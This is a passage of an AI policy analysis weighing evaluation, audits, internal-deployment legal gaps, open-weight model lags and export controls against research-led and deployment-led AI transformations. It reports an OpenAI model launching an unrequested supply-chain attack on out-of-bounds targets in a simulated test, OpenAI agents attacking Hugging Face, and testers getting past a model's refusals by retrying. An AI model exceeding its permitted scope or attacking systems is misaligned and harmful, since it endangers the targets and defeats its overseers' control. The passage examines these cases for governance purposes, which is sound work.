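| Subject experts | AI researchers | Clinicians, caseworkers and other users | Hardly |
| Legal access | Developers' internal models, tools and logs | Deployers' records and workplaces | No, because it concerns different organisations |

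Engineers and statisticians are therefore a good hedge, but a government needs two sets of legal powers, because a right to inspect OpenAI's internal models doesn't give it access to a hospital's records.

The $84 million budget also wouldn't cover both cases equally. IFP assigns $52 million to four areas of work, including $38.3 million for developing and running evaluations, mostly on national security. It includes some money for studying how organisations use AI, but not on the scale of a hospital trial. Medical regulators and other sector agencies already know how to assess trials, so funding them for this work and having CAISSI lend them engineers would probably be better.

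Britain has begun to fund separate bodies. According to techUK's *Budget Bytes*, the 2026 budget included £23 million for an AI Economics Institute, less than a fifth of the new money for AISI. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports that another £40 million will establish a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents with rogue agents. This unit could be useful whether research or deployment leads the transformation, since a rogue agent could come from a laboratory or an insurer's claims department.

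### How much can existing tests tell a regulator?

METR's *time horizon* is a common measure of how much work a model can do unsupervised. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures to find the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. In May 2026, METR said that measurements of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long. If a model solved three of those five, its true success rate on similar tasks could be from about 15% to 95%.

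A regulator can learn from this that a model often completes tasks that take a person two working days. She can't tell whether it could handle a two-month research project, which matters more for a research-led transformation. Most real research is also harder to score than a task with a known solution.

IFP expects tests to last many years before they need major updates, so that engineers can later move to other work. This looks optimistic given METR's experience. METR introduced the latest version of its tests in January and was warning about the limit by May. Longer tasks are also slow to prepare. Timing three experts on each of 20 month-long tasks would take a combined five years of working time.

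AISI's tests of attacks on computer networks are closer to a real danger. In September, The Next Web reported results for a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber filters switched off. In a simulation, the model completed an attack on a software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, although nobody had asked for one and the targets were out of bounds. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, did so in 6.3% of runs.

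This finding was useful before wide release because it suggested the new model needed stricter limits on its access. If runs are independent, ten runs at the higher rate have a 97% chance of including at least one such attack, compared with 48% at the lower rate. But a regulator can't learn from the test how often Astra would do this with its filters on, or whether it would succeed against a company whose security staff were trying to stop it. The test also provides only indirect evidence about research ability.

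A small biology trial can leave the effect of AI help very uncertain. In a randomised trial of 153 laboratory novices, 4 of the 77 with help from mid-2025 AI models succeeded on the main outcome (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). A rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the first success rate to the second runs from 0.2 to 2.8, so the models might have greatly reduced the novices' chances of success or nearly tripled them.

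The trial is evidence against the claim that those models made difficult laboratory work easy for beginners, but it provides little evidence about moderate help or about experts. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. No trial of this kind with 2026 models seems to have been published, so a regulator deciding on a current model would have to extrapolate from much weaker ones.

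DualChem, a newer chemistry test, is faster but less like laboratory work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale AI, a data and testing company, developed it with CAISSI. Its 600 questions cover chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale tested about 30 models, which typically answered around half the questions correctly. The best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even after flagging a question as potentially dangerous.

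DualChem could help a regulator compare models and find weak safeguards, but a correct answer on paper doesn't show that a novice could use it to make anything. Scale's policy head says governments need their own tests because models learn the ones that are widely distributed. He is right, though his company benefits from the argument. If the questions leak, later scores may show only that a model has seen them.

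OpenAI suggests using *perplexity*, alongside other evaluations, to set shared capability thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the words that come next. It can still measure improvement after models have solved every task in a fixed test. But scores are comparable only if evaluators use the same unseen text and allow for differences in how models divide words into pieces. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether a model will attack a network or whether a hospital can rely on it, so it would be better used to trigger further tests than to replace them.

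### Audits and embedded evaluators

An audit usually tests a company's conduct. Winter and Bullock want auditors to check whether a developer's safety policies are adequate and whether the developer follows them. They would introduce audits after transparency and reporting duties, so that auditors have something to check the company against.

Illinois provides for independent audits in SB 315, and California has turned to a registry of AI auditors. A registry can make auditors easier to find, but it would do more to keep them independent if it also recorded who pays each one and removed those who did poor work.

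The companies that signed the White House accord in September agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, a month later, so the auditors may at first have little to check. A committee of each company's board is to review compliance. The accord is voluntary, and the administration hasn't said how it will monitor it.

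Embedded evaluators would work inside a developer and might see far more than an annual auditor. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed them in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September and committed his company to having them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. The arrangement suits a research-led transformation, because an evaluator who is there every week could notice that agents had taken over work that researchers did a few months earlier. It would reveal much less about a deployment-led one, because an evaluator in Anthropic's office can't see how, for example, an insurer's staff use Claude.

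The value of such a placement depends on its conditions. The Associated Press points out that AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. An evaluator who spends a year among researchers may also come to share their assumptions, or hope for a job there. Fixed terms and a public salary would reduce these pressures. The contract should also let evaluators report directly to the government, and stop the company from ending it over an unwelcome finding.

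Fist and colleagues would place CAISSI staff inside frontier developers. They would also let CAISSI contract with the companies to support safety research, for instance by subsidising compute for their alignment teams. Both ideas are reasonable, but it would be awkward for the same officials to fund a team and judge its work. Separate managers and budgets for funding and evaluation would help.

### Independence, and who must act

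Public evaluators can also come under pressure from their own government. The Associated Press reports that CAISSI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, and that the White House recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. In October, the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics fear that politicians could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Supporters say that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

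Fist and colleagues want CAISSI to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official, and consider its autonomy more important than its size. A direct line is compatible with autonomy if the official receives the findings but can't change them. In a research-led transformation, it could save weeks. A law could protect CAISSI by giving its director a fixed term and requiring it to publish its methods and non-sensitive results on a schedule.

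An independent finding may still have no effect. AISI can't require a developer to delay a release, and CAISI's tests are part of a voluntary system. Only the AI Office has strong powers, because it is part of the European Commission, which can restrict a model, withdraw it from the EU market or fine its provider.

In November 2026, AISI's directors warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they were highly uncertain. They also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham responded by seeking an international agreement, which he hopes G20 leaders will sign in November 2027 (WSOC-TV, *UK's Burnham warns the world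 is at an AI tipping point*), but he acknowledged that the world couldn't wait that long to act. A research-led transformation that gave only six months of warning could be over before the summit.

Developers also lack a way to check one another. OpenAI says it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and that pausing its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A public evaluator could give developers some information about each other's standards by testing them all in the same way, but only if every frontier developer had to take part.

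A modest legal duty would require the developer to explain to the evaluator in writing, within, say, ten days of a serious finding, what it will change. A named official would then have to decide whether to act and record the reasons. For a fault in a hospital tool, the supplier and the hospital should answer, and the medical regulator should decide. This wouldn't guarantee a good decision, but it would make the finding harder to ignore.

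## Which rules lose force if the change stays inside laboratories?

Most AI rules begin to apply when a company supplies a product or releases a model to outsiders, or when somebody uses AI in a decision the law regulates, such as hiring. A developer that uses a model only for its own research can go months without doing any of these things.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace this gap to product-safety law, which assumes that companies finish developing a product before anyone uses it. That assumption doesn't fit a research model, which the developer uses to build the next model.

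### Sale, release and regulated decisions

Product liability usually applies only when a product has been supplied, so if nobody outside the company has received the model, there is no customer to compensate for a defect. US courts already recognise a duty of reasonable care, so an outsider whose computers the model damaged might still sue for negligence, but only after the damage was done.

Rules on automated decisions depend on how people use AI. Texas House Bill 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affects access to jobs, loans and similar opportunities. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that it could have covered an employer who advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. The bill would not have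 required an assessment for ten thousand AI agents designing a new model, because they make no decisions about consumers.

Testing rules often depend on release. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025, would require developers to give the Department of Energy code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not deploy its model. But the bill defines "deploy" as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so the ban would have no effect on a model used only internally. Kwon and Casper add that officials can't request material about systems they don't know exist. That problem looks easier to solve than the lack of any penalty for internal use, because only five to ten US companies work at the frontier and the department could ask each of them for a monthly list of models.

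### Six months inside one company

A hypothetical Californian developer has annual revenue above $500 million and a small research office in Dublin. On 1 January 2027, the day New York's RAISE Act takes effect, it starts using a new model for AI research. Training the model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the state thresholds. The company releases the model on 1 July.

A six-month gap between having a model and releasing it is long, but it has happened before. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. He also cites METR's finding that in early 2026 internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average.

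| Month | Inside the company | Which authority learns of it | Which authority could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Agents gain access to research code and thousands of chips | New York knows the company from its registration, but not the model; the EU's AI Office may know of the model from a notification during training | The AI Office, if the AI Act covers internal use |
| February | Engineers retrain the model daily and connect it to more tools | None, unless the company considers the changes material | The AI Office, on the same condition |
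| March | Agents take over half the experiments | California and New York receive a confidential risk summary at the end of the month | The two states, but only by fining the company for breaking its disclosure duties |
| April | Agents find a training method that is twice as efficient | None, because a discovery isn't an incident | Nobody new |
| May | The company trains a successor with 6 × 10^25 operations | Perhaps the AI Office; the successor is below the state thresholds | The AI Office, if the Act applies |
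| June | The company prepares to release the first model | The states receive a second summary; public evaluators learn more if the company invites them | The White House, by blocking the release |
| July | The first model goes on sale and the successor starts internal research | Customers, the public and the AI Office, through reports due at release | The AI Office, courts and sector regulators |

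With the two-month lead that METR found, a company could start using a model internally and release it before the first quarterly summary was due. The summaries cover only frontier models as the states define them, so the company would not have to mention the model's successor at all, even though it would be the company's best model by July.

The February changes show another weakness. SB 53 and RAISE let each developer set its own criteria for when a modified model needs new disclosures. Suppose a developer ignores any improvement below 5% and makes 20 daily updates that each improve the model's research by 3%. Together they improve it by 81%, and none requires a disclosure. Comparing each version with the last disclosed version, instead of the previous day's, would fix this.

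The June entry reflects current practice. ARI (2026), a US advocacy group, reports that the Trump administration regularly blocks releases of frontier models, on criteria it hasn't specified. This is a strong power, but it could backfire in a research-led transformation, because a blocked company would still have the model and could use the chips it had reserved for customers for research. The lost revenue might slow the company later, but perhaps not within six months.

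Earlier notice alone would not let the states do much. According to ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks of frontier AI.

### How far does the EU AI Act reach?

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and the general-purpose models inside them. It applies to a system once the provider puts it into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". The Act would therefore seem to cover the company's research agents once staff in Dublin use them. The company would have few duties as a result, though, because the Act's main duties for systems concern listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, and AI research isn't on the list. If the Dublin office also used the model to rank job applicants, that use would probably be high-risk.

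The duties for high-risk systems would not yet apply during the six months, even to the hiring tool. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives their new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems (originally 2 August 2026) and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The duties on models with systemic risk matter more here, since they include evaluating the model and protecting it from theft. They begin when a provider places the model on the market. Pistillo's best argument that they cover internal use relies on recital 97, in the Act's preamble. Under this recital, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. Research agents need tools and access to code, so almost any useful internal model would be part of such a system. Kwon and Casper agree, but they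 cite Pistillo for the point, so their agreement adds little independent support.

The company's lawyers could reasonably reply that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, which fairly describes this one. They could also cite Recital 97, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which lifts the model duties for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But the recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, which weakens this second argument.

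The Commission's guidelines help only a little. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*, they treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service, or that affect people's rights in the Union. A model that chooses which posts a social network shows its users would clearly qualify. It is harder to say whether a model that designs its successor is essential to a product, because the company can keep selling its current product without that model.

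Another exemption covers models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo thinks it is narrow, and compares it with EU chemicals law, where scientific research means controlled work with less than a tonne of a substance a year. Work on a commercial product using thousands of chips would fail such a test on both scale and purpose. But he admits the comparison is uncertain, because the collider at CERN is scientific research on an enormous scale, and EU data-protection law counts privately funded technological development as scientific research.

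If the company kept the model and its results away from staff in Europe, it could probably avoid the Act until release.

Pistillo calls the matter an open question. The European Commission acknowledges that its guidelines don't bind developers and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A ruling would probably take much longer than six months. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, but this helps little if the Act doesn't cover the model.

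It is also unclear what the AI Office would receive. Kwon and Casper expect it would mainly get the developer's general safety framework for an internal model, because the Code of Practice ties the detailed report to market placement. But if building the model into an internal system counts as placement, the detailed report should be due at that point. The Commission could settle its own position by stating this in the guidelines, and should do so before a developer has a reason to dispute it.

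### Do sectoral rules become useless?

Sectoral rules provide almost no warning of a research-led transformation, but they become important again when its results leave the laboratory. A company that wants to sell an AI-designed drug must still submit trial plans to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before testing it on people. The FDA can judge whether the drug helps patients without knowing how a model found the molecule. Equipment for a power grid has to meet the operator's technical standards, and a bank's supervisor can object to a new lending system.

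If a laboratory suddenly produced thousands of new applications, such checks might be the public's main protection, so the EU's delay could do harm. After a release on 1 July 2027, the high-risk rules on credit assessment and critical infrastructure would still be five months away, and those on medical devices and machinery thirteen months away. Older product-safety and financial rules would still apply, but officials would lack the Act's specific requirements when the new products arrived.

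The checks also depend on how many applications an agency can review. In the United States, a company can generally begin a first human trial 30 days after the FDA receives its application, unless the agency puts the trial on hold. Suppose, hypothetically, that reviewers can properly assess 200 applications a month and submissions rise from 150 to 600. Each month, 400 trials could then begin without a proper review, unless the FDA put them on hold without reading the applications carefully.

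Some procedures let an applicant proceed if the agency doesn't object by a deadline, but a company can't sell a drug until the agency approves it. If an agency can decide 50 cases a year and receives 400, it has a backlog of seven years' work after one year. The approval requirement would still keep unreviewed drugs off the market, but patients would wait longer for some very good ones, and politicians would press the agency to hurry. Agencies should find out now which of their procedures allow applicants to proceed by default, and prepare to extend those deadlines if applications surge. They could also train reserve reviewers, who would be useful even if deployment led the transformation instead.

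Reviewing products before approval doesn't prevent harm that requires no approved product. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a foreign adversary that steals a poorly guarded algorithmic secret and builds powerful models of its own. An internal agent could also attack a network, either on its own or because an employee redirected it. If a developer used its model to trade on financial markets, regulators might notice because they can examine the trades. But most software needs no approval and can reach millions of people in a day.

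In the invented example used earlier to compare programmes, sectoral rules scored 1 in the research-led case. If well-staffed product checks raised that score to 3, sectoral rules would have the highest expected value whenever the probability of the research-led case was below 40%, up from about 29%. The higher score assumes that the worst harms have to pass through a regulated product, and for stolen weights or a cyberattack, even a score of 1 may be too high.

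### Duties that start with internal use

The most direct remedy is to start a developer's duties when it begins to rely on a model internally. SB 53 and RAISE partly do this by requiring developers to review their risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", so a company could run agents on a tenth of its chips and claim in good faith that the requirement didn't apply.

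Kwon and Casper describe two ways to draw the line. A functional test would be based on what the model does: whether the company relies on its work, whether it has access to sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. These criteria are close to what matters, but officials would depend on the company's own description. A mechanical test would be based on a quantity such as the total computing the model has used in internal work. A model running on 10,000 chips would reach a limit of 1 million chip-hours in just over four days, and one on 100 chips would reach it in about fourteen months. Officials could check this more easily, but the test would include harmless work such as summarising meetings and miss a small group of agents that made a crucial discovery.

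Developers can reasonably object that early duties would slow ordinary research, including safety research. Some tests require a model without its usual safeguards, so requiring every protection that customers get would make little sense. The company may also need to use a model for a while to learn what it can do. The rules would meet much of this objection if they required a short notice at the start and a fuller assessment before the agents can change important code or launch large training runs. Security duties should apply first, because a model can be stolen before it is released.

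### Rules for companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would impose the duties on the company. They compare frontier AI with banking, where a failure in a firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Drugs rarely become more dangerous after leaving the factory, so it makes sense to regulate them one by one. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year, or plans to this year.

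A company-based rule suits the research-led case well. The successor in the example falls below the state thresholds because AI made training more efficient, and Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a law based on compute should count such a model anyway. A company-based rule avoids that question and can also cover employee vetting and the protection of algorithmic secrets, which aren't properties of any model.

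SB 53 and RAISE already base their thresholds partly on company revenue, which is a poor measure when the change stays inside laboratories. A start-up could raise $3 billion, spend it all on automated research and sell nothing, and it would owe neither state a summary of internal use. A threshold based on research spending would cover it.

One objection to a spending threshold is that a developer could evade it by splitting its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. Their answer is weaker to the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers that spend less. Better algorithms could make a spending threshold obsolete, just as they do a compute threshold. In that case, they recommend massive investment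 in protecting critical infrastructure, and they admit they have no very good answer for how to regulate everyone behind the frontier.

A company-based threshold also determines only who has duties. The two authors take no position on what those duties should be, and the possibilities they list range from disclosure to the kind of constant supervision that nuclear plants have. One of their examples, which would combine well with early duties, would have a developer report at regular intervals and whenever it made a major decision likely to increase capabilities substantially. In the six-month example, officials could then learn in January that the agents had gained access to the research code, and in May that the company was training a successor with the agents' method.

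The rules would still need penalties that matter to a company with no immediate plans to sell anything. Kwon and Casper suggest barring a developer from releasing models until it shows that its internal use complies. This would work on a company that needs customers, but much less well on one that expects to gain more by keeping its model to itself. Their proposal of personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems would be harder to ignore, though someone, probably an employee, would first have to discover the lie.

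## Which rules lose force if the change comes through wide use?

Rules for frontier developers cover perhaps ten companies. If deployment leads the transformation, most of the decisions that help or harm people will be made in hospitals, insurers, schools and small software firms, which will never train a frontier model.

### What oversight of developers misses

The sepsis tool that missed two thirds of cases is a good example, because the fault appeared only when hospitals used it. As Narayanan and Kapoor explain in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the model relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. That clue came from the diagnosis itself, so it was available in testing but not in hospitals, where staff needed the warning before anyone had made a diagnosis. The tool also swamped doctors with false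 alerts. Someone who knew how a ward works might have caught these problems, but an inspector at a frontier developer would never have looked at the tool.

Harm can occur even when no product is faulty. Automated trading may have contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. A review of each trading program might have found nothing wrong if the trouble came from many programs reacting to one another. The response included circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too sharply.

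Changes in work are even further from the developer. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the most important risks to come from people and organisations pursuing their own interests. They include among these risks heavy job losses in some occupations, worse working conditions, inequality and mass surveillance. For example, a call centre could use a perfectly reliable model to time its staff's toilet breaks. An accurate safety report from the developer would not protect the staff, who would need labour law.

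Newer open-weight models are also below the compute thresholds, as DeepSeek's R1 probably was. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations, a little over half the EU threshold, and that DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 took less. Once such a model is published, its developer can't see who is using it or block them. Built-in refusals provide little protection. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task in tests, and that the testers got past this by retrying a few times.

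Oversight of developers still helps in this case. The provider of a closed model can monitor use, ban users, strengthen safeguards and withdraw the model. If 5,000 companies have built products on one model with a dangerous fault, the provider can protect all their customers with a single correction, whereas sector regulators would have to find the companies one by one. But an attacker who discovers the fault can exploit it in all of those products, as worms did with faults in Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Supervisors should therefore look most closely at the models that the most organisations depend on, which may not be the most capable ones.

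### How far behind are open-weight models?

Oversight of developers can also limit who gets a new capability, but only until an open-weight model has it too. Several groups have measured how long that takes. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many benchmarks, and its *Open-weight models* adds a separate index for cyber skills. AISI runs its own hacking tests. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five areas, according to Digital Today. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index from the company Artificial Analysis. Fist and colleagues give a single figure for Chinese and open-weight models, based on historical trends.

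| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, general index | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models with best closed ones, general index, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models, cyber tests | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models, cyber index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
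| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro with US models, several fields | About 8 months |
| Fist and colleagues | Chinese and open-weight models with the frontier | About 8 months |

The choice of task explains some of the spread. AISI found that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well on 70 short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. On longer simulated attacks, it matched only Opus 4.5, from November 2025. One of these simulations has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the evidence for the longer lag weaker because it has only a few such simulations.

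The groups also measure the lag from different dates. Suppose a closed model is released on 1 January and remains the best until 1 April, and an open-weight model matches it on 1 August. AISI would count seven months from the closed model's release, while Epoch would count four from the last day no model was better. CAISI's eight-month figure fits AISI's method, since CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, to be level with GPT-5, released in August 2025.

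Epoch also sets a low bar for catching up. It recalculates its index many times from random samples of the benchmark scores, and counts an open-weight model as caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations. If the open model's best estimate had to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would be six months. The average gap of 8 index points is about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months. Much the same gap can therefore be described as four months or eight.

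The true gap may be larger still. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more to public ones. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch adds that leading companies don't always release their best models. This matters most in a research-led transformation, where the public could be comparing open-weight models with released closed models while companies already had better ones internally.

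For cyber defence, planning on a four-month lag is safer than planning on eight months, because being ready too early does less harm than being ready too late. The lag on AISI's tests has also been shrinking. It was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. But AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps that the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

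### What can a few months buy?

Restricting access to a closed model can give a country time to prepare, roughly until others can deploy an equally capable model. Fist and colleagues expected that Chinese organisations could deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. In August, that left the United States about four months to prepare.

The defences they propose take much longer. Operation Patchlight would use frontier AI to find and fix flaws in open-source code over three years. The Great Refactor would translate hundreds of millions of lines of vulnerable code into Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, and secure the most important software libraries before 2030. If Patchlight progressed evenly, it would be 11% complete after four months and 22% after eight. That early work could provide far more than its share of the benefit if it started with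 code that most other software uses.

Fixing an individual flaw is faster. Software companies customarily get up to 90 days to issue a fix before the finder publishes the flaw, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. But customers may take much longer to install the fix, because they have to test it and schedule downtime. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes that most attacks exploit known flaws that companies haven't yet patched.

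Delays between publishing a security fix and installing it have become more dangerous. Anthropic reports that working out an attack from a fix used to require scarce specialists, and that frontier models have largely removed this obstacle. In late October, Epoch AI found that an open-weight model could also do this, for one browser, before users had received the update. Restricting closed models can't delay attacks that rely on a capability that has already spread, so organisations will have to install fixes faster.

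Time also helps only defenders who can use it. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But Hugging Face has plenty of engineers, so its success doesn't show that a rural hospital could do the same. A critic in the same article says a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Attackers can use open tools too, and researchers found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Paying for a rural hospital's security staff may do more good than delaying a model by another month.

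### Measures that can change sign

Narayanan and Kapoor divide resilience measures into four groups and call three of them "no regret". Those three should suit both kinds of transformation. They are protecting democratic institutions, building expertise, and direct safeguards, which include incentives for defenders to adopt AI. The fourth group decentralises AI through competition, open model releases, wide access to AI for defence, and several regulators instead of one. These measures might make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

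Calling the direct safeguards "no regret" is slightly generous, because helping defenders adopt AI often means giving AI agents access to the networks of banks and power companies. If the agents came from a model that its developer couldn't control, they would already have access to those networks. Fist and colleagues propose an AI Security Office to test American AI for "sleeper agents", meaning models with hidden harmful behaviour. That testing should come before the government pays for wide adoption in critical infrastructure.

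The decentralising measures can help in one case and do harm in the other, and so can several others:

| Measure | Likely effect if deployment-led | Likely effect if research-led |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | Organisations can run and adapt models privately | More groups may automate research without supervision |
| Promoting competition | Lower prices and less dependence on one model | More pressure to neglect safety work |
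| Faster adoption | Earlier benefits, with more integration errors | Fewer chips for research now, but more revenue to buy chips later |
| Export controls | Slower adoption abroad | More time before rivals catch up |
| Licences | Fewer suppliers and slower releases | More control over who develops dangerous models |

Open release has substantial benefits for ordinary users. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient data to anyone, and no supplier can change or discontinue the model. An open-weight model may also be much cheaper. AISI estimated that one of its long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheaper models didn't always progress as far through the attack.

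In a research-led transformation, a ban on open release might not affect the models that matter, because their developers would keep them private anyway. The ban would matter if a developer planned to openly release a model that could automate research. Open release would also do less to keep power from concentrating. If automated research made closed models improve five times as fast, an open-weight model four months behind would be missing the equivalent of twenty months of progress at today's pace.

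The Institute for Progress includes faster adoption in its proposed strategy for a research-led transformation. If automated research crossed an agreed risk threshold, the government would encourage developers to move chips and staff towards serving customers, building applications and making AI safer. This is attractive because the public would get something in return for slower research. But customers bring in revenue, which buys more chips, so the shift would have to last to do more than postpone the problem.

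In a slow deployment-led transformation, rules may delay adoption for little benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a "high-risk" category such as insurance can include both deciding claims and converting scanned forms into text. Rules based on the task would let insurers automate form conversion while regulators focused on claim decisions.

### How much time can export controls add?

Fist and colleagues estimate that US companies have about ten times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, and that this keeps American models about eight months ahead. They think the United States could extend its lead to more than two years. Stopping *adversarial distillation*, in which Chinese companies train models on the outputs of American ones, might add about seven months, according to an industry estimate. Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could raise the compute advantage to well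 over a hundredfold and add "several months" more. Stopping distillation would bring the lead to about 15 months, so these controls and the remaining measures would have to add more than nine months to pass two years. Reaching that lead therefore depends on nearly everything going well, and Operation Patchlight would take longer than two years.

The value of a compute advantage also depends on how fast algorithms improve. Fist and colleagues say that training efficiency may be rising tenfold a year or more. At a tenfold rate, a rival with a hundredth of the compute could reproduce a capability after two years, if it learned the same methods. If automated research raised the rate to a hundredfold a year, it could do so after one year. A developer that kept its methods secret could pull further ahead. In a research-led transformation, protecting algorithms may therefore matter as much as restricting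 chips.

In a deployment-led transformation, export controls on chips would deny some foreign hospitals and factories useful computing and would not address most of the harm AI does at home. They might still be worthwhile for military reasons. In a later reply to the writer Derek Thompson, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call the controls a modest intervention on which reasonable people can disagree. They doubt the controls do much to stop dangerous capabilities from becoming widely available, because open-weight models are only months behind the leading models.

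### The case for nonproliferation

Nonproliferation includes export controls, licences to build or distribute powerful AI, and bans on open-weight models. The argument for it is that a government can supervise a handful of developers but not thousands. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer able to automate AI research had an independent 2% chance a year of disastrously losing control of its systems. The chance of at least one disaster in a year would be about 6% with 3 such developers and about 45% with 30. This argument is strong in a research-led transformation, where one careless laboratory could cause a disaster, but much weaker if the main harms come from bad hospital software and unfair employers.

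Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nonproliferation creates single points of failure. Someone may leak or steal the weights, a safety technique that every licensed model relies on may fail, or a cheaper training method may let others catch up. Any of these could defeat the policy at once, and a government that had relied on it would have few other defences. With fewer suppliers, more products would also share the same vulnerabilities. Only the licensed companies' researchers would have the deep access that safety research needs.

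They also expect the restrictions to escalate. Nuclear controls were somewhat enforceable because bombs require enriched uranium, but the core techniques for building AI are already public. To keep dangerous capabilities out of general use, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then customers' access to closed ones, and perhaps what research people could publish. They reasonably ask supporters of restrictions to say in advance where they would stop.

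A more immediate obstacle is that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, which make several of the leading open-weight models, are all Chinese. An American licensing law could stop an American company from publishing its weights, but not a Chinese one. The US government can influence Chinese releases only indirectly, by restricting chips and distillation or by reaching an agreement with China.

Still, the objection about single points of failure is stronger against relying on nonproliferation alone than against adding it to other defences. Suppose restrictions fail half the time, society's defences fail 40% of the time, and the two fail independently. Serious harm then gets through 20% of the time, compared with 40% under the defences alone. The restrictions would stop helping if they led governments to neglect the defences so badly that these failed 80% of the time.

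Neglect on that scale is possible. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that resilience requires Congress to find money and many agencies to cooperate, while a president acting alone can restrict AI companies. Restrictions are also satisfying because they burden the companies that create the risk. A government that wants both restrictions and defences should fund the defences when it imposes the restrictions, instead of promising to do so later.

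### Are cyber and biological defences fast enough?

Better cybersecurity is useful in both cases, because criminals attack hospitals whether or not AI automates research. Kapoor and Narayanan are fairly optimistic about it. They note that for years free tools have found certain flaws better than any unaided person could, and that defenders gained the most because they know their own systems and paid for much of the work. They concede that for a time in the internet's early days, teenagers could bring down leading websites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now.

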